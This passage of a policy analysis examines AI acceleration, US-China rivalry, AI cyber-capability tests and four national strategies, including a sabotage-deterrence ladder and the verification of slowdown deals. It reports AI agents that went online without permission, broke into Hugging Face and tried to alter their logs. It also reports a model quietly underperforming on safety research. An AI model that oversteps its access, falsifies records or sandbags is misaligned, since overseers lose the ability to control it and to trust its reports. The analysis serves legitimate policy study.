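In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig explains why the Pentagon may be slow to adapt. Few senior officials understand AI in depth, and AI companies do not give national security a high priority. Each military service favours its own domain, so cyber, which has no service of its own, tends to lose out in budgets and promotions. The military also lacks the competition that can put private companies out of business if they fail to adapt. Danzig also thinks organisations tend to use a new technology to do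 their existing work slightly better. One of the interviewers, Teddy Collins, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, recalls officials who considered making one process 30% faster a big change.

Several national security leaders interviewed by Pruet and colleagues also thought adoption would be decisive. Danzig, one of the interviewees, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

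Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a short lead in AI would decide a conventional war. It is a weaker reason where software alone can do the damage. A state with a better model for cyber operations could use it without building a factory, provided it already had people authorised to conduct them.

### The United States and China

The leading AI companies are American, and so is most of the computing power behind the largest known models. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. The estimate compares only two sites, so the gap between the countries' total computing power could be larger or smaller. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia,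 and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

Seven percent of Colossus 2 equals about 105,000 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less compute than that, so a lack of chips would not stop a Chinese company with Anthropic's methods from training a comparable model.

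The shortage would matter more once the model started doing research. Todd estimates that each H100 could run ten AI workers, which would give the Huawei site about one million and Colossus 2 about 15 million. The larger workforce would also have more compute for its experiments. If AI took over research, a country with fewer chips could fall further behind each month, even if it had started with an equally good model.

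#### Copying and theft

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models on the market. They are further behind the models that American companies have built but not released. This difference would matter more during an acceleration, because companies would use their newest models internally first.

A state can also steal a model or the methods used to build it. In the RAND collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cites an earlier RAND finding that leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run and adapt AI.

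A rival that stole the leading state's newest model every month would never be more than about a month behind in what it could use, however long it would take to develop such a model itself. But if AI progress were ten times faster than today, a one-month gap would equal ten months of progress at today's pace. The rival would also need enough chips to benefit fully from the stolen model.

For some purposes, a rival state can use an AI model without stealing it. Maschmeyer (2026) notes that a Chinese government hacking group used Anthropic's Claude to automate a cyber attack in 2025.

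#### Whether China is running the same race

Some American analysts believe China, like the United States, aims to lead the world in AI. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* says that leading companies in both countries are racing to achieve AGI and that both governments treat global AI leadership as a strategic imperative. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that China declared in July 2026 that it intended to dominate the United States in the AI race.

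But a country can try to lead in AI without trying to reach AGI first. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, suggests that China might be a "fast follower". China would let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and count on using them better in its economy and military. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI developed by a private company.

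The evidence does not show which description is right, since declarations of leadership fit both. A government may also change its goal if it starts to believe that an intelligence explosion is close. If China is mainly a fast follower, the United States gains less by speeding up its own research than by protecting that research from theft and adopting the results well.

### Cyber operations

Most of the general reasons to doubt a first-mover advantage are weaker in cyber operations, where AI can find and exploit flaws without waiting for anything to be manufactured.

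On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a much easier test, a simulation of a small, poorly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in.

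Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives more detail:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety rules.

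AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real defender might notice an intruder during a typical 15-hour run.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set of tests, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers now need tests with active defenders, although these are much more complex and expensive to build.

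Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and both models solved it the first time AISI tested them. If AI progressed ten times as fast, models would make more than four years of progress at today's rate while AISI built the next test. Models went from the easy network to the hardened one in less than eight months. At ten times that pace, a similar advance would take a little over three weeks, which is less time than many organisations need to install security updates.

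#### From break-ins to strategic attacks

Breaking into one network falls far short of disabling a country's defences. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) explains why cyber attacks between states have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have had trouble predicting what their operations would do, working within complex secrecy rules, and gathering enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

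Sulmeyer expects AI to significantly expand the strategic potential of cyber operations, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. The AISI result strongly supports this part of the argument. With AI, a government with enough specialists for ten difficult operations might be able to attempt thousands.

More AI experts would not necessarily make the effects of a cyberattack predictable. An attacker cannot rehearse on the rival's real networks without risking discovery, and if it missed even one backup system, the rival might still be able to retaliate. Fearon adds that if both sides suspected intruders in their own military systems, each might be less confident about starting a war.

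#### Attack and defence

Danzig calls the first-mover advantage in cyber "significant but perishable". A state that gets a better model first can fix its own systems before others attack them, or plant backdoors in a rival's systems. But much of the world's software is shared, so publishing a fix also protects the rival and may reveal the flaw the state found.

Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Maschmeyer expects defenders to benefit more, because AI is good at detection but struggles with deception. The Zero Energy results, which came after he wrote, are some evidence against his view, but the test had no active defenders, so it reveals little about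 deception.

Real attacks have so far been less advanced than the tests. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models are cheap, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Defenders are also moving faster. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

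Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in mainly digital fields, since AI would speed up both. That seems more likely for a large software company that can test and install patches automatically than for a hospital or power station with old equipment. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years. Faster AI progress could bring such attacks sooner without making the old equipment any easier to replace.

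### Weapons for people without expertise

Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups than about a state with a decisive weapon. States have reasons not to use biological or chemical weapons, including fear of retaliation and of harming their own people, but some individuals have no such reasons. If everyone could get a weapon and only one person in 100 million tried to use it, there would be 80 attempts worldwide.

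An attacker needs more than knowledge. Mitre stresses that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, and Fearon notes that producing and delivering one on a large scale has been a further obstacle. The Los Alamos researchers conclude that AI has not yet enabled individuals to threaten a nation's survival, but warn that this may change.

For a while, only the most advanced models can give an attacker much extra help, and their developers can monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. Brundage argues that governments should use this period to prepare, because equally capable open models will follow. If AI progress became ten times faster and open models stayed four months behind, governments would have four months to prepare for 40 months' worth of new abilities at the previous pace, and vaccine factories would not work ten times as fast.

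Acceleration could also leave countries safer if AI improved disease detection and vaccine design before it helped attackers. Chan and colleagues warn that models capable of helping to make biological weapons could instead arrive before adequate safeguards.

### AI systems that act on their own

Loss of control means people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. It is a security problem as well as a technical one, because the system could attack computers in other countries or interfere with a government's own defences.

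In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cyber tests separately inside the company. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions.

Incidents like this could cause trouble between states. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. Washington might not know what had happened, particularly if the agents had altered their records. Threats of retaliation would not deter the agents, because deterrence assumes an opponent that recognises risks and responds to threats, as the Los Alamos researchers point out.

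Acceleration would make such failures harder to correct. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over research, people could lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems, and a faulty system could pass its flaws on to its successors. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, a company's models would advance as much during a month-long investigation of an incident as they now do in ten months. The company could pause development, but fear of competitors would make that harder.

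Rivals may also have the most in common on loss of control. Brundage argues that the United States and China would each prefer the other to keep control of its own AI.

### How fear alone could lead to an attack

A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before it becomes more dangerous. Mueller considers this the most relevant way an AI race could cause a war. Targets could include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, models or researchers, and methods range from missile strikes to cyber attacks and covert sabotage.

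What matters is whether leaders believe a rival is close to a breakthrough, even if it is not. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability, in the leaders' view, that the rival will soon gain a decisive advantage. Let L be the loss they expect if it does, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the expected cost of attacking. If they considered nothing else, they would attack when:

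p × s × L > C

Suppose L is 100 and s is 50%. If attacking would bring the leaders a loss of 10, they attack once they think p is above 20%, even if the true probability is 1%. If the attack is likely to lead to nuclear retaliation and the loss is 60, they do not attack even if they are certain about the rival's breakthrough. Deniable sabotage that would bring a loss of 1 looks worthwhile at any p above 2%.

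Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at just over 50%. The chance that one country would gain a decisive advantage is lower if Fearon is right, but a frightened leader might treat the two chances as the same.

The calculation also suggests that covert attacks are more likely than open ones. Mueller warns that threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker who expects to remain hidden, and that even a small chance of success can justify an attack that takes very few resources. Some strategists would go further and have states openly threaten sabotage as a policy of deterrence.

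Faster AI progress makes waiting for better information less valuable. At today's pace, leaders who think a rival is four months from a breakthrough could spend a month checking and still have three months to respond. If progress were ten times faster, the rival might need only 12 days. Leaders might then have to choose between acting on weak evidence and risking a serious loss.

Leaders might still hold back for several reasons. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely because the risks and losses would outweigh almost any gain. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. If China is a fast follower, attacking American AI companies would destroy the research it hopes to copy. Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s and thinks countries would need more than a few years to integrate it widely. Leaders who shared that view would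 have little reason to rush.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make conflict more likely. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which countries are unsure what their rivals can do, so faster and more transparent progress could be safer. Brundage expects speed to encourage carelessness and leave less time for diplomacy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also describes an all-out race as dangerous, especially if leaders expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

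Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which a software-driven acceleration would not provide by itself. The acceleration could run on chips that companies already own, so a rival government would have to guess how far it had gone.

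## Four national strategies and the case for and against each

A government that fears a rival's hidden acceleration has four main options. It can try to stay ahead, threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far, agree with its rivals to slow down, or strengthen its own defences while regulating AI development lightly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects that superintelligence, if built soon, would escape human control, divides the options similarly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

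### Keep the lead

This strategy aims to keep one country, usually the United States, far enough ahead to develop advanced AI safely. It has four premises:

1. The leader can stop rivals from buying or stealing what they need to catch up.
2. A lead gives the leader time to make its AI safe.
3. The leader would use that time for safety.
4. Rivals would put up with being behind.

The main tool for holding rivals back is export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to other countries. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper describing two possible versions of 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead over China in AI and one in which the two countries are level. According to ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the paper recommends doing more to keep controlled chips away from Chinese laboratories.

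Smuggling weakens these controls. For example, a company in Singapore could buy chips under a valid licence and send them on to China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes requiring sellers to get a licence for each sale and owners to report every resale or move, so inspectors could compare the chips on site with the records. Chips could also detect which country they are in by timing signals from several known landmarks. Manufacturers could add this feature to existing chips by updating their firmware, the software closest to the hardware.

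China already has enough chips to train a strong model with efficient methods, so even perfect export controls would mainly limit how many AI systems it could run as researchers. The controls would therefore do more to protect a lead after AI had taken over research than before.

ChinAI questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. If the decisive period lasts ten years instead, Chinese chipmakers will have time to improve, and the controls will have given them a protected home market.

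Export controls also do nothing to stop theft. Preventing it requires secured data centres with vetted staff, isolated networks and help from counter-intelligence agencies. These measures slow research because staff can share less. Leading companies may also be years away from reliably keeping out the most capable states.

#### Whether a lead buys time

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead at today's pace of progress, and it stops improving its models to work on safety. A follower would catch up in eight months at today's pace, 16 months at half that pace, or 24 days at ten times today's pace.

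Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. An eight-month lead would last one year only if the follower slowed to two thirds of today's pace, and two years only if it slowed to one third. Export controls might slow the follower that much if research needs a lot of compute, but a follower that stole the leader's newest model would catch up almost at once.

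The leader might not use its lead to work on safety, because American companies also compete with each other. Anthropic admits that if one laboratory paused alone, it would mainly change which company was in front. A national lead therefore gives time for safety work only if the government can restrain all its leading companies, or the companies can agree among themselves to slow down.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control. Before the first nuclear test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Supporters of this strategy reply that an authoritarian state might otherwise build advanced AI first. That is a good reason to want the lead, but it does not show that the leader would slow down once ahead.

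#### A national project

A government could restrain its companies by merging their work into one project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. MIRI argues that under a national project, one authority could impose safeguards and fewer dangerous models would spread.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that a rival could easily spot such a project by satellite and attack it before it succeeded. The project would also need top researchers, many of whom are Chinese nationals. MIRI adds that whoever controlled the project might use it to seize power.

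A looser public-private partnership would leave AI development to companies, while the government supplied security and intelligence and kept the right to intervene. This would be quicker to set up and look less like a bid for dominance. But the companies would keep competing unless the government used its powers to set a common pace.

If self-improvement comes fast, a lead in AI is worth the most, but rivals also have the most reason to steal the technology or attack. If it comes slowly, rivals have years to build their own chips, and using AI well matters more than having it first. If it never comes, the leader will have given up chip sales and worsened its relations with China for a modest advantage.

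### Deter by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

A state that races towards superintelligence endangers every other state, because it could lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position, even without a treaty.

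They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyber attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

For the threat to work, states have to be able to see a rival's project, disrupt it and keep the conflict from growing.

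#### Seeing a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would be easy, because one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or the workplace messaging service Slack would be enough. Satellites can also find large data centres.

But a satellite cannot show what the chips inside a building are doing, and a software-driven acceleration could run on chips that had been serving customers the month before. Stolen messages would reveal more, but a spy could misread them, and there might be fewer to steal once AI systems did most of the research. Even METR's staff, who worked inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could not measure the company's speed-up precisely. An intelligence agency working in secret would probably be less certain.

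MIRI makes the related criticism that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states spy on the work and sabotage it. MIRI considers the visibility of the work and the potential to sabotage it high while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this problem. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections rather than relying on spying alone. AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the project was building a forbidden model. If that worked, the regime would depend on verification just as much as a slowdown agreement does.

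#### Disrupting it

A state might try to protect its project by burying the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

One giant data centre would probably be hard to defend, but sabotage is less effective against a project that can move to other sites. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to carry out more than 50 training runs at once, each using 10^26 operations over three months. Destroying one site would not erase the company's methods or the copies of its models stored elsewhere. An attacker could slow the research by cutting power to the largest sites, because the AI systems doing the research need chips to run on, but it might have to keep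 attacking.

#### Keeping the conflict under control

Nuclear deterrence mainly aims to prevent a visible act, the use of a nuclear weapon, whereas MAIM would have to prevent a gradual build-up of research capacity with no obvious point at which it became intolerable. If one state set its limit at a threefold acceleration and its rival believed the limit was tenfold, the rival could exceed it without realising.

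Secrecy also makes sabotage a less reliable deterrent. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it helps conceal sabotage. But a threat deters only if the target knows about it, and a state that expects covert attacks may mistake an accident for an attack.

They answer that states should agree on the ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them. They compare this last promise to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. That treaty came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, which suggests that a similar agreement on AI could take too long. MIRI rates the risk of war under a sabotage regime as high.

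If AI progress accelerated quickly, a state would have little time to check its evidence before deciding whether to attack. Slower progress would be easier to watch, but each step might seem too small to justify sabotage. If progress never became self-reinforcing, states could still attack each other over projects that were never dangerous.

### Agree to slow down

Several proposals would have AI developers, governments or both limit the pace of progress together.

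In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI development. The company expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. An agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides when those conditions are met.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked outside targets. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

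1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

This plan would slow progress without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's June statement was more open to a temporary pause.

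The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its "Plan A", the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each country would regulate its own companies and other countries would check that it did. The group gives this plan or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse.

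#### Whether the extra time would help

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers have real examples to study.

Slowing AI development helps only if the time gained goes into safety work. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint as separate from progress in safety and from the ability to judge risk. A company could obey a limit on the pace of development and still put its spare staff and chips into new products. If safety research relies on AI, models that quietly do worse at it, as GPT-6 Astra did, would waste some of the time gained.

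Critics also question Anthropic's motives. Scientific American notes that the June proposal came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and quotes a computer scientist who accuses AI companies of joining a "hype train". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. These criticisms are a strong argument for having someone other than the leading company set the pace, but they don't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

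#### Whether rivals would agree

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses game theory to explain why slowing down alone does not work. A simple example also shows how good verification has to be.

Suppose each country values the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A country that secretly races while the other slows gets 4, but if the other finds out, the deal collapses and both get 1. If d is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, so keeping the deal is better when d is above about 33%. If secret racing could win a lasting advantage worth 10 instead of 4, keeping the deal would be better only when d is above about 78%.

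A faster feedback loop increases what a country could gain by cheating on an agreement, so the agreement needs better verification. However, leaders who thought they might lose control of their own AI would see less to gain from racing in secret, so weaker verification might be enough.

The terms of a deal are another obstacle. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Amodei wants talks with China but would keep the export controls, which help preserve the American lead. China might see such an offer as a request to stop catching up.

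The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US-China competition over AI has already held back work on international safety rules. Even so, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took around a Chinese state visit in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit anyone's research, but it could help if runaway American agents broke into a Chinese network, because Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack.

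#### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors would check that the work each country declared followed the rules and that nobody was secretly using large numbers of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep a secure record of what they do | Unsolved technical problems; countries may not trust each other's suppliers |
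| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, which must match the declared total | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
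| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected violations | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The three methods that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

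The six methods cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the equipment has many other uses. Plan A's supporters reply that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. They expect the first verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

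The remaining 1% could still matter. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used no more than 30% of the world's AI compute. The world therefore had the equivalent of at least 5.7 million H100s, 1% of which is 57,000. If one country gathered those chips in one place, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Plan A's supporters argue that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. That is plausible if the open projects keep advancing, but less so if the deal stops them from advancing for years.

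Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a training run at the limit would, after three years, match one that originally needed about 16 times as much compute. If it improves sixfold a year, the multiple would be 216. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly verified limit may not address the danger it was meant to prevent. Countries would have to keep lowering the limit or find a way to measure automated research directly.

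Embedded evaluators could do some of that measuring. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI then made agreements with four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). A US-China deal would need similar access to Chinese companies, and each side would suspect the other's evaluators of spying.

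The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic agrees that earlier agreements took decades of work on trust and equipment, and says there isn't that much time now. This is a reason to develop the tools before a crisis, but a weaker reason not to try, because a partial system of interviews, whistleblowers and spying could start much sooner.

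#### Competition law

Even companies in the same country may not be allowed to slow down together, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety. In 2004, the European Union abolished waivers of this kind for individual agreements. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the call within a day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

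Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

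A law that set the same speed limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its competitors. It would also partly answer Karpf's objection about who sets the pace.

An agreement would be most valuable if self-improvement came fast, but only if governments had prepared it beforehand. Slower progress would give engineers time to develop the sensors and taps. If progress never became self-reinforcing, a fixed cap on compute would have delayed useful AI for nothing, while a limit only on unusually rapid progress would rarely have taken effect.

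### Build resilience and regulate lightly

Under the fourth strategy, governments would accept that AI will keep advancing and try to limit the harm it can do. They would fund software patching and biodefence, give defenders wide access to good AI, and regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models. Supporters expect bottlenecks and slow adoption to give society time to adapt, and think strict rules on development would do more harm than good.

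US policy is close to the light-regulation half of this strategy. In late September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

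David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, dismisses stricter proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that license drivers. He has a point about speed, because an agency that took a year to approve each model would be judging outdated models. But Kahn replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026) that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aircraft makers, for example, need certification before they can sell a new model.

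The assumption that progress will be slow is less secure, because slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back a software-driven loop inside AI companies. Rules on uses would also come too late to affect such a loop, because they apply only once somebody uses a model for a regulated purpose. The accord's audits might detect an acceleration earlier, but the companies can ignore them while the accord is voluntary.

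#### Whether defences can keep up

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage where it matters most. Popular software such as the Chrome browser gets frequent updates, but power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years. Some cannot stop running long enough for an update, some need an old program to work with their other equipment, and some use software from a company that no longer exists. An attacker could make many digital thermostats switch on and off together, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

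More AI could increase the backlog of unfixed flaws in a country's essential systems before reducing it. Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and engineers fix 800, so the backlog grows by 200 a month. If AI doubles the number found and engineers still fix 800, the backlog grows by 1,200 a month. Defensive AI helps in this case only if it also speeds up testing and installing the fixes.

Biology raises a similar problem, because a virus can spread before anyone has a vaccine. MIRI is pessimistic about relying on faster defence for this reason. Defences that work against many diseases, such as stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air, are a partial answer because a country can put them in place before it knows which virus to expect.

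Resilience is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. Spare transformers, for example, reduce the damage from hackers, storms and ordinary faults. The strategy works best if AI self-improvement is slow or never takes off. In a fast acceleration, it would still limit some of the damage, but it wouldn't slow self-improvement or keep the resulting systems under human control.

Governments can also build resilience without adopting light regulation. A country can patch its water systems and still regulate AI companies, so doubts about voluntary rules are no reason to neglect defences.

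### How the strategies compare and combine

| Strategy | Depends most on | Fast self-improvement | Slow self-improvement | No take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead | Holding rivals back and using the time for safety | Valuable but dangerous | Advantage may fade | Lost trade, modest benefit |
| Threaten sabotage | Detecting a dangerous project early | Little time to check | No clear point at which to act | Risk of needless conflict |
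| Agree to slow down | Verification | Most valuable, if ready in advance | Time to build the tools | Cost depends on the type of limit |
| Build resilience, regulate lightly | Defences keeping pace with attacks | Limits some damage | Works well | Still useful |

Of the four scenarios MIRI considers, a halt is the only one for which it rates the risks of war, misuse and losing control all as low. But MIRI already wanted a halt before it made these ratings. It also assumes that the halt works, while conceding that one would be difficult to achieve.

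Hendrycks and colleagues combine sabotage threats with chip tracking, better security and domestic chip production. Strong security protects models from theft, but it also hides projects from the rivals who are supposed to monitor them. Sabotage also works against resilience, because an agency that wants to break into a rival's data centre has a reason not to disclose flaws in common software, which hospitals in its own country may also use.

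Export controls can help or hurt a slowdown agreement. Records of where chips are would make hidden data centres easier to find, and the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. If it insisted on keeping its lead permanently, Salib's objection would apply and China would have little reason to sign. A national project to win the race would be even harder to reconcile with a slowdown, because few rivals would believe a country was doing both.

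The threat of sabotage might persuade states to negotiate, because inspections are better than constant attacks. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the AI Futures Project sketches sabotage of China as its "Plan B". Holding sabotage in reserve could make a deal more attractive, but using it after signing would probably end the deal.

Resilience is compatible with almost any of the other strategies. The main conflict is over how widely to share powerful models. Giving them to every hospital and water company helps those organizations defend themselves, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the models from. Publishing the models openly would give up the lead and make them impossible to recall. A compromise is to let trusted defenders use the newest models under supervision for a few months before general release. That would help large software companies much more than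 a water company that needs years to replace its equipment.

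## How to plan when the likelihood is unknown

Each of the four strategies suits some futures better than others, and a government has to start on one before it knows which future is coming. It could plan for the future it thinks most likely, plan for the worst one, or look for a robust strategy, which does acceptably well in many futures and can be changed as evidence arrives.

The table gives invented costs for three plans, in arbitrary points. Each figure includes the money spent on preparation and the damage that remains.

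| Plan | Cost without an explosion | Cost with an explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet that there will be no explosion | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Prepare fully for the worst | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Prepare in stages | 5 | 55 | 15 |

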